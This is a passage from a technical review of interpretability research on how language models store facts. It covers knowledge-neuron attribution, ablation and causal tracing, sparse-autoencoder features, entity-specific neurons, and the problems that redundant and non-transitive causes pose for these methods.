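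A small experiment on another model found the opposite. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used the attribution method to score neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small on 20 prompts, then set the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. If each score were the effect of ablating one neuron, and the top scores were positive, setting any of these neurons to zero alone would lower the probability, so the rise would have to come from interactions among the 20. Scaling the layer could also explain the rise, because a neuron may raise the probability when the rest of the layer is scaled down but lower it when the rest is at full strength.

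Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust a prediction that has already formed in the residual stream, and that a high integrated gradients score shows that a neuron influences a prediction, not that it stores the fact. The experiment is weak evidence against the original findings in BERT because it covers one layer of one model and selects a fixed 20 neurons per prompt, which is less strict than keeping only the few that recur across wordings.

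### Which texts activate the neurons

If a neuron expresses a fact, it should respond to the fact in ordinary text as well as in templates. Dai and colleagues used the Bing search engine to collect 210,217 texts that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, and 266,020 that were chosen only for containing the subject. They masked the object in the first group and random words in the second, and added a third group of randomly sampled prompts. The neurons had these average activations:

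| Text | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The knowledge neurons responded far more to texts likely to express the fact. The neurons chosen by activation were highly active on all the texts, which helps explain why suppressing them changed the answer so little.

Individual texts show a finer distinction. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the method selected one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Their average activation was 6.36 on a text that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one that called it perhaps the country's most iconic destination. Both texts name the city and the country, but only the first expresses the relation. (Some of the reported values for other texts are as low as −0.59. BERT's nonlinear function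 cannot produce an output below about −0.17, so Dai and colleagues probably took these measurements before applying it.)

In the first group, the blank replaced the object, so a city name might belong there, but in the second it replaced a random word. A neuron that responds whenever a capital city belongs in the blank would therefore be more active in the first group, even if it represented nothing about Ireland. Texts about other countries' capitals, with the city masked, would be a better control.

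### Changing facts and erasing relations

Dai and colleagues also tried to change what BERT would answer by editing the weights of the knowledge neurons. They took ten facts that BERT knew for each relation and chose a new object of the same type at random, such as a different city. To limit damage to other facts, they edited only neurons that appeared in fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. They replaced each neuron's value vector v, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, with

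v′ = v − t + 8t′

where t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one. No training was necessary.

BERT's top answer changed for 48.5% of the facts, and the new object became the top answer for 34.4%. When the researchers edited the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0.0%. The method failed for about two-thirds of the facts, but each edit changed only about four neurons, and Dai and colleagues expected that including more would raise the success rate.

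Random neurons are a weak control because rewriting the value vector of a neuron that is nearly inactive on the prompt does almost nothing. Neurons that are active on the prompt but unrelated to the fact would have been a better control. The edit also adds the new answer's embedding with a weight of 8 but subtracts the old answer's embedding with a weight of 1. A successful edit therefore shows that the neuron can carry a new answer to the output, but is weaker evidence that the neuron had stored the old one.

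To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the effect in perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a probability of 1%.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
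|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The erasure was fairly selective, but it only weakened the relations. For citizenship, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. For place of birth and occupation, it was below 0.1% even before the erasure, so there was little knowledge of these facts in BERT to erase.

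### Zero, neurons and paraphrases

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the baseline as an input that represents the absence of a feature. An activation of zero fits this description in that the neuron then adds nothing to the residual stream. But if the neuron is rarely at zero, the usual objection to zero ablation also applies to the score. The neurons that Dai and colleagues chose by activation were rarely at zero. Their knowledge neurons, by contrast, averaged −0.018 on random prompts, which suggests that zero was close to a normal value for them. This average is only a rough guide if it was measured before the nonlinear function.

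The method also assumes that single neurons are the right unit of analysis. If BERT represents Dublin by a pattern across several hundred neurons, each may get a small score, but the relative threshold will still select those with the largest. The output therefore looks much the same whether the fact depends on four neurons or four hundred. Measuring how much of the answer's probability the selected neurons account for would help distinguish these cases. By this measure, an average fall of 29% leaves most of the probability unexplained. Dai and colleagues list interactions between neurons as a subject for further work.

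Finally, the selection rule assumes that paraphrases share the neurons that express a fact. If the model used one set of neurons for "The capital of Ireland is ___" and another for "___ is Ireland's main seat of government", the rule would discard both sets. Later evidence suggests that the neurons do vary with the wording for some facts. The rule can also keep neurons unrelated to the fact, because the paraphrases all require the same word, of the same grammatical type. Researchers have since used the same approach to find neurons for grammatical patterns.

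Prompts about other facts would help to remove such neurons. In Balogh's experiment, eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the correct answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". A filter that compares paraphrases of one fact could keep all eight. A planned improvement to *knowledge neurons* might remove them by adding negative examples, which express a different fact in the same way, and excluding neurons that respond to both facts.

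## Neuron attribution in later language models

Dai and colleagues scored BERT's neurons at a blank that a single token could fill. Models that generate text have no blank. They predict each token from the residual stream at the last position, so researchers score their neurons there, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is". The attribution formula still works, but an answer may be several tokens or a whole sentence long, and its first token may reveal little about the rest.

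Scoring neurons also takes longer in larger models. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons, while Meta's Llama 7B has 352,256. Even scaling a whole layer at once takes 640 gradient computations per prompt in Llama 7B (20 steps in each of 32 layers), each through a network about 60 times as large as BERT-base. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that one search for knowledge neurons took about 20 seconds in GPT-2 and five minutes in Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B.

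### Scoring neurons in one forward pass

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, do without gradients. They run the model once and calculate how much each neuron's output would raise the log probability of the answer if the model made its prediction at that point:

score = log p(answer | x + nv) − log p(answer | x)

Here x is the state of the stream at the last token just before the MLP layer adds its output, n is the neuron's activation and v is its value vector. The term p(answer | x) is the probability the answer would have if x were the final state, so computing it takes only the model's last matrix and the softmax function. The score leaves out anything later layers do with the neuron's output. It is also reliable only if the last matrix, which was trained on the final state, gives meaningful probabilities for earlier states.

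An example based on theirs shows why they use logarithms. Suppose four possible tokens have logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first has a probability of 3.2%. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises this probability to 19.7%. Doubling its activation raises the probability to 64.4%. The first half of the doubled activation adds 16 percentage points and the second adds 45, but in log probability they add 1.81 and 1.19, which divides the credit more evenly.

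The same effect appears across layers. Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the first state of Llama's residual stream to the last. The log probability of the answer rose steadily over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mainly over the last 20. Scoring neurons by the rise in probability therefore selected only those in layers 23 to 31 (counting from 0), while scoring by the rise in log probability selected neurons from layer 17 onwards.

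They compared their score with seven others that need only one forward pass. The test questions had languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months as answers, and there were 1,350 for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama 7B. For each question, they used each score to choose ten MLP neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero and ran the model again. The average probability of the correct answer was as follows:

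| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Rise in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Rise in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation divided by the answer's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Inverse of the answer's rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
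| Activation times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The rank is the answer's position in the list of tokens that the value vector promotes. The new score did best, though two others came close. Removing the most active neurons made the correct answer more likely, and Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing tokens. They did not compare their score with integrated gradients or ablation, so the experiment supports the score as a fast method but does not show that it finds better neurons than knowledge attribution does.

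Ten neurons accounted for more than half of Llama's average probability, but many others contributed too. On questions about capitals, the positive scores of all MLP neurons added up to 77.6 and the negative scores to about −72.5, for a net of 5.1. The top 100 neurons had a combined score of 6.3, more than the net but only 8% of the positive sum.

### Neurons that activate other neurons

A neuron can matter without promoting the answer itself, by activating a later neuron that does. Yu and Ananiadou call the later one a value neuron and the earlier one a query neuron. To find query neurons, they use the fact that a neuron's activation depends on x · k, where k is its key. Since x is a sum of everything earlier components wrote to the stream, x · k is a sum too, if one leaves normalisation aside. An earlier neuron with activation n and value vector v contributes

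query score = nv · k

If x · k is 5 and an earlier neuron contributes 2 of that, the earlier neuron provides 40% of the input that activates the value neuron.

Yu and Ananiadou also applied both scores to individual coordinates inside attention heads. In each model, the ten layers (attention or MLP) that most promoted the answer were all in the upper part. The MLP value neurons received much of their input from attention in the middle and upper layers, and that attention depended on MLP neurons in the lower and middle layers, at any position in the prompt. Setting the 1,000 highest-scoring early neurons to zero cut the probability of the answer by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Testing unrelated questions would have been a useful control, since early neurons might be needed for almost any answer. In Llama, at least, the query neurons varied a lot between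 prompts. On questions about capitals, only one query neuron ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the prompts, compared with 18 value neurons.

Yu and Ananiadou found the value neurons easier to interpret than the query neurons, few of which had a recognisable meaning. One value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 large promotes the names of countries, including "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland". It could help the model answer with a country's name even if it doesn't represent any particular fact.

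### Long answers and neurons common to many questions

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) turn each question into a multiple-choice one instead of adding up the log probabilities of a long answer's tokens. They take the wrong options from other questions on the same subject and tell the model to reply with a letter, so its answer is one token however long the correct option is. They use three prompt templates and shuffle the options so that the answer does not depend on a particular letter.

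Their method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA), then applies integrated gradients. In Llama 2, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, f and a gate g. The researchers increase f from zero to its actual value in 16 steps while keeping g fixed. They report finding worse neurons when they varied g instead. This is puzzling, because the product goes from zero to its actual value either way, and by their definitions the two scores should be equal.

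The neurons that score at least 0.2 times the maximum form a cluster for that question. QRNCA multiplies each neuron's score by a weight that is smaller for neurons that occur in many clusters:

weight = log(number of questions / (number of clusters containing the neuron + 1))

With 552 questions, a neuron that occurs in nine clusters has a weight of 4.0, one that occurs in 275 clusters has a weight of 0.7, and one that occurs in every cluster has a weight of almost zero. The method keeps the 20 neurons with the highest weighted scores, then discards any that occur in more than 30% of clusters, which leaves about 13 to 15 per question.

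Chen, Dejl and Toni tested the selected neurons on 552 questions about six school subjects and 600 facts in six languages. They set the neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B and divided the average change in the probability of the correct answer by the change for unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons are no more relevant to their own question than to others.

| Method | School subjects | Languages |
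|---|---|---|
| Original knowledge attribution, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without the weight | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA without discarding common neurons | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Full QRNCA | 5.6 | 36.0 |

The discarded neurons promoted option letters, punctuation marks and words such as "in" and "and". Balogh found similar neurons in GPT-2 small. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the same group of 27, which pushed the model towards function words.

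A high ratio does not mean that the neurons determine the answer, since suppressing them changed the model's choice for only 18% of the school questions and 25% of the language questions. The multiple-choice prompt also contains the correct answer, so some of these neurons may help the model recognise or compare options but play no part when it has to produce an answer without them.

### Facts whose neurons change with the wording

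Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases of a fact share the neurons that express it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 27,610 facts by selecting neurons separately for each phrasing and computing

consistency = neurons selected for at least two phrasings / neurons selected for any phrasing

If three phrasings of a fact select the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {E, F}, only one of the six neurons, A, appears more than once, so the consistency is 1/6, or about 0.17. Chen and colleagues call a fact inconsistent if it scores below 0.1. Using Dai and colleagues' scoring formula, they found that 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 7B and 84% in Llama 3 8B. Even the consistent facts in Llama 3 8B averaged only 0.16.

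Two other attribution methods gave similar figures, and all three classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent in Llama 3 8B. All three are versions of integrated gradients and may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference between the two groups' consistency scores, but they used those scores to form the groups, so a difference was inevitable.

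Their editing experiments are a more direct test. They erased facts by setting weights of the selected neurons to zero, using either the neurons for one phrasing or those for all phrasings combined. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording fails | Other wordings fail | Unrelated answers stay correct | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One phrasing | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
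| Inconsistent | One phrasing | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Consistent | All phrasings | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | All phrasings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons of one phrasing hardly affected the other phrasings. Erasing the neurons of all phrasings affected more of them but seriously damaged the model. The damage may reflect the number of neurons erased, which is larger when the sets overlap less. In every row, the model still answered the original wording correctly at least 64% of the time, so the selected neurons were seldom necessary even for the phrasing used to select them.

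Chen and colleagues propose replacing knowledge localisation, the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of neurons, with query localisation. On this view, a fact's neurons depend on the question, and attention selects which ones the model uses. When they reduced the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell, while those of neurons for other phrasings barely changed. This is weak evidence that attention selects among stored alternatives, because the MLP layers at the last token can get information about the subject only through attention, so weakening attention should reduce the activation of any neuron that responds to the subject.

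The researchers then chose neurons by their scores across all phrasings, using 0.7 times the mean minus 0.3 times the standard deviation. On inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing these neurons made 30% of the other phrasings fail, while 88% of unrelated answers stayed correct and perplexity rose by only 9%. Many facts classed as inconsistent therefore seem to have some neurons that matter across phrasings, which the cut-off for individual phrasings may have missed. The 77% figure is best read as a measure of how unstable the selected sets are, not as proof that the model stores those facts separately for each phrasing.

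### Sparse-autoencoder features

Results may also be unstable because single neurons are the wrong units. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons and was trained on about two trillion tokens, so it probably stores more facts than it has neurons, in which case each neuron must help store several facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, argues that features from sparse autoencoders are better units. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations into a longer list in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs the original list from it. Each entry in the longer list is a feature and corresponds to a pattern across many activations.

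They compared features with knowledge neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To ablate a feature, they set it to zero, reconstructed the activations and put them back into the model. Ablating the most active feature of the residual stream after an MLP layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of ablating a single neuron. Ablating all the selected features lowered it by about 85%, compared with about 45% for all the selected neurons.

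The features were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini's predictions of how active each unit would be on a text correlated with the actual activations at about 0.6 for features and about a quarter of that for neurons. Chen and colleagues also chose features and neurons linked to five relations and varied the share of input facts that expressed those relations. The features were nearly inactive when no facts expressed the relations and became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were active throughout.

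As a practical test, they trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them by zeroing weights. When they used features to choose the weights, the models failed on about 70% of reworded questions, compared with about 25% when they used neurons. Using features also preserved about 70% of unrelated answers, compared with 20% for neurons.

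Some of the difference in the ablation results comes from the choice of units. A residual-stream feature can carry information from every earlier layer, whereas a neuron carries only its own contribution. Features of the MLP activations are more comparable to neurons, and ablating them had an effect only about a tenth smaller than ablating residual-stream features. But one feature still spans many neurons, so ablating it is a larger intervention than ablating one neuron. Errors in the reconstruction could also account for part of the drop in probability.

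Other evidence favours neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Features initially did better than neurons, but the gap closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with a more accurate attribution method, and about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. They also studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

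Ye and colleagues had also found neurons and features about equally interpretable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines the same question for transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. Its subtitle describes many of these features as "neurons in disguise". Features did better than neurons in the experiments on erasing facts, but attribution errors may have made neurons look worse than they are.

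### Neurons for particular entities

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a subject, such as Barack Obama, whatever the question about it. This reverses the approach of Dai and colleagues, who kept the fact constant and varied the wording. The researchers took 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on general prompts. For each entity, they chose the neuron with the highest

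stability = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. The score measures activation, so a separate causal test is needed to determine whether a neuron contributes to an answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 198 of the 200 entities. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and "Paris" written in several languages led to a single neuron of its own, so these neurons respond to more than one string of tokens.

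Yona and colleagues tested whether the model needed the neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by negative numbers. At a factor of −3, a score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed automated checks for a loss specific to one entity without general damage. But a negative factor reverses a neuron's output rather than just removing it, so the loss may overstate how much the model depends on the neuron.

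They also tested whether a neuron was enough to identify its entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token an average entity representation and activated the neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, at up to 200 times the normal change, so the 63% is probably optimistic.

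The method failed for 69 entities, including George Washington, China and Italy. Some neurons were less specific than the term "entity cell" suggests. Madrid shared a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shared one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, so the neuron may respond to that word.

Results in other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, passed the activation test |
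|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Single neurons that give access to an entity therefore seem common in Qwen2.5-7B, but there is little evidence for them in Llama or Mistral.

### Early and late layers

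The studies point to very different layers, largely because they take their measurements at different places in the prompt:

| Study | Model | Place measured | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | End of the subject's name | 0–5 of 28 |
| Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Subject | Early to middle layers |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | End of the subject's name | 13–22 of 48 |
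| Chen, Dejl and Toni | Llama 2 7B | Multiple-choice answer | 15–18 and about 30 of 32 |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama 7B | Last token of the prompt | 17–31 of 32 |
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base | Blank | Top layers of 12 |

Attribution measured at the subject's position points to neurons in early or middle layers, while attribution measured where the answer appears points mostly to neurons in later layers. Both results can be right if early neurons identify the subject, the next layers add its attributes, and attention passes the relevant information to late neurons that promote the answer. Yu and Ananiadou searched every position for query neurons and found them mainly in the lower and middle layers, which fits this account.

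Differences between models explain some of the remaining variation. When Yona and colleagues ran the same search on four models from other families, the chosen neurons were generally deeper and spread over more layers than in Qwen2.5-7B. The layers can also differ within one model. Hochman and colleagues found that the alternative sets of layers that could retrieve a fact were longer and deeper than the set the model normally used. Blocking the usual set may therefore make later layers look more important.

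Hochman and colleagues found that most facts needed several layers of processing at the subject, while Yona and colleagues found that activating one early neuron was often enough to recover an answer. These findings may be compatible, because all the later layers still ran when Yona and colleagues activated a neuron. The neuron may only have determined which entity those layers retrieved information about.

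## What each method assumes

Each method compares a model's output under two conditions and gives credit to whatever differs between them. The conditions, the units and the measures vary, so a high score supports a different conclusion in each case:

| Method | What the researcher changes | Baseline | Unit | Usual output measure | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input counterfactual | Words or features of the input | The original input | Word, feature or concept | Predicted label or rating | The output depends on that part of the input |
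| Ablation | An activation in an ordinary run | Zero, an average or a value from another text | Neuron, attention head, layer or direction | Logit, probability or accuracy | The model needs the component while everything else is intact |
| Knowledge attribution | Neuron activations, scaled up from zero | Zero | Neuron at the position where the answer appears | Probability of the correct answer | The neuron raises that probability, alone or together with its layer |
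| Causal tracing | An activation in a run with a corrupted subject | The corrupted run | State, or group of layer outputs, at one token | Probability or logit difference | The clean activation is enough to bring back part of the answer |

The output measure can make a damaging patch look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. In a corrupted run, the model often strongly favours the wrong answer. Damage pushes all answers towards equal probability, which hurts the wrong answer most. Suppose the logits of "Paris" (correct) and "Rome" (wrong) are 2 and 8 in the corrupted run, and a damaging patch changes them to 1 and 3. The logit difference rises from −6 to −2, although the logit of "Paris" has fallen. Looking at each answer's logit separately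 would reveal the problem.

### Circuits with two causes

Suppose an answer depends on two components with activations a and b, both equal to 1 on the prompt and 0 at the baseline. In an OR circuit, either component is enough to produce the answer, while in an AND circuit the model needs both:

OR: y = a + b − ab

AND: y = ab

In both circuits the output y is 1 on the prompt and 0 at the baseline. Ablating a sets it to 0 while b stays at 1. Restoring a sets it to 1 while b stays at 0. The version of integrated gradients that scales a whole layer raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The last column of the table adds a circuit in which each component contributes half, y = (a + b)/2.

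| Test of component a | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in y after ablation | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rise in y after restoration | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ablating a has no effect in the OR circuit because b alone still produces the output. Restoring a has no effect in the AND circuit because b is still missing. Ablation therefore identifies necessary components, and restoration identifies sufficient ones.

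Integrated gradients gives the same score in all three circuits. The gradient of y with respect to a is 1 − b for OR and b for AND, so as b goes from 0 to 1, the gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 in the OR circuit and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the AND circuit. Both average 1/2. The circuits differ in the order of their gradients, which averaging discards. In these simple cases, the gradient at the start of the path equals the effect of restoration and the gradient at the end equals the effect of ablation, so a researcher who kept both values could tell the circuits apart.

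Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show what this means for a multi-layer model. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Patching corrupted values into the clean run breaks the answer at the head, the neuron or either word's embedding. Patching clean values into the corrupted run restores the answer only at the neuron, because each of the other patches supplies only one of the two words the neuron needs.

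The neuron's clean activation can restore the answer by itself because it already reflects everything the model computed before it. A peak in a causal trace may likewise mark where the model has finished combining information, even if most of the computation happened earlier.

Whether a state is necessary or sufficient also depends on the rest of the run. Meng and colleagues leave the words that express the relation intact in their traces, so a restored state is sufficient only in combination with those words. The choice of the other prompt affects the result as well. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation would locate where the model represents the language, and might not affect the components that recall the city.

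In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for all three kinds of circuit in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections between components twice, once by removal and once by restoration. They classified connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as additive. On the task of choosing between two names, which Zhang and Nanda also used, almost all the connections in an OR group came from components with the same function, while AND groups typically combined components with different functions. Removing one OR connection had little effect, as expected.

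Additive groups contributed considerably more to the output than the other two kinds, which favours methods that test one component at a time. But the labels depend on the cut-off the researchers choose, since an additive connection that narrowly misses it in one search would look like AND or OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping about the same number of connections in both searches. The proportions also varied with the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while another found far more additive connections, so the counts are weak evidence of how common redundancy is in the model.

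### Redundant causes

Mueller argues that testing one component at a time systematically misses some causes. Researchers usually change a single component and count it as a cause only if the output changes. But if two components are each enough to produce the output, changing only one of them makes no difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller reasons that neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, since researchers can delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Mueller adds that single-component tests may miss some kinds of information more than others, because a model may encode some kinds more redundantly.

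The third premise is the weakest, because successful pruning shows that a model can do without some weights, but not that several components were producing the same effect at once. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up. When effects add up, each component makes a measurable difference that a researcher can find.

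Measuring effects by probability can also make additive components look redundant. If two neurons each add 4 to the correct answer's logit lead over its only rival, and nothing else favours either answer, ablating one neuron halves the lead but lowers the correct answer's probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%.

Chen, Yang and colleagues found OR connections, and Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers for most facts. Both results are some evidence for real redundancy, but neither shows that the redundant parts were all contributing at the same time. One may have been a backup that became active only after the researchers disabled the other. Philosophers call this preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later.

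Mueller claims that ablation finds the active component in a case of preemption but misses the backup. This is true only if the backup can fail. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If Billy never misses, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw, so removing either rock alone does not change the outcome.

To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends ablating a component when it is active, activating it when it is not, and counting it as a cause if either test changes the behaviour. This works for the OR and AND circuits but can fail with three components. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of a, b and c are 1. Ablating one component when all three are active leaves the output at 1, and activating one when all three are at zero leaves it at 0, so both tests miss every component. Integrated gradients detects all three, giving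 each a score of 1/3, because its path passes through the intermediate values at which each one affects the output.

Testing combinations would also solve the problem, but their number grows quickly. BERT-base's neurons alone form about 679 million pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, building up a set one component at a time. However, this search could stall at the first step in the three-component circuit, because no single ablation has any effect there.

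### Chains of causes

Mueller's second argument is that dependence is not always transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), the hiker ducks (B), and the hiker survives (C). The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the survival does not depend on it.

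Joseph Halpern described conditions that guarantee dependence passes along a chain from A to B to C. In one version, for every possible value of B, some value of A must be able to produce it, and every path from A to C must go through B. Mueller argues that chains of neurons will rarely meet such conditions, because many other neurons influence B and A can usually reach C through any of the neurons in B's layer. Mueller concludes that dependence in neural networks will generally not be transitive unless B is a bottleneck, such as the complete residual stream.

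This conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, because the bottleneck conditions are sufficient for transitivity but not necessary. If A raises B, B raises the output, and A also raises the output by other routes, then B is not a bottleneck, but the output still depends on A. Mueller presents Halpern's other set of conditions as both necessary and sufficient. One of them requires that a value of A determine a value of B, which Mueller considers unlikely because so many neurons influence B. On a particular prompt, however, those other neurons have definite values, so each value of A produces one value of B.

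The chain breaks in the hiker's case because two effects cancel: the boulder endangers the hiker but also makes the hiker duck. In a linear network, the corresponding sum is

total effect of A = (effect of A on B) × (effect of B on y) + effect of A on y by other routes

If one unit of A raises B by 2, one unit of B raises y by 3, and the other routes from A to y lower y by 5.9, the total effect is only 0.1. The effect would be exactly zero only if the routes cancelled perfectly or if a nonlinear function blocked the signal, for instance by turning negative inputs into zero. In most chains some dependence probably remains, but it may be very small. Mueller anticipates this reply and points out that strong links can combine into a weak total effect, and that researchers usually discard components below some threshold. This weaker claim is sound, though how often it applies is an empirical question.

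Recent evidence suggests that partial cancellation is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers tend to write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). If the two vectors have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

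The researchers varied the size of the earlier layer's contribution to test whether the next layer was responding to it. The larger they made the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. In the directions where the earlier layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended either to reverse the contribution completely or to strengthen it by about half. A neuron that writes in a reversed direction could have a large effect on the next layer and almost none on the output, while a neuron that writes in a strengthened direction would pass its effect on. It is therefore not safe to assume by default that effects are transitive, or that they are not. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it may not apply to early results on GPT-2.

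Mueller's case study shows that researchers can miss earlier steps in a computation if they keep only components that affect the output. Marks and colleagues had used sparse-autoencoder features to trace how Pythia 70M, a small open model, continues a numbered list with "4". They found no incoming connections to one attention feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, so it was unclear how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of the output. Features in layer 0 detected particular numbers, features in layer 1 detected series of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detected increasing series. A parallel chain of features went from detecting commas in general to detecting commas in lists of numbers.

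The earlier features may still have affected the output, with effects below the original search's threshold. Either way, the original search missed them, and measuring the intermediate feature corrected the omission. The new search also picked up a feature for numbers in a particular citation format, which probably reflected the prompts rather than the way the model counts.

Mueller therefore recommends treating each connection in a causal graph as local, rather than assuming that one component affects another just because a chain links them. Researchers should keep some components that matter only for later components, and use varied prompts and separate test sets to filter out accidental ones like the citation feature. Mueller also proposes building small models with known redundancy and non-transitive chains to check which methods find them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching,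 in which a changed activation reaches only one chosen later component. This can show whether A acts on the output through B, or acts directly while B only amplifies or dampens the signal.

### How later layers compensate for ablation

Preemption is well documented in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, it compared two effects on the logit of the model's top answer: the direct effect, with all the other layers held fixed, and the total effect of replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts and letting the later layers respond.

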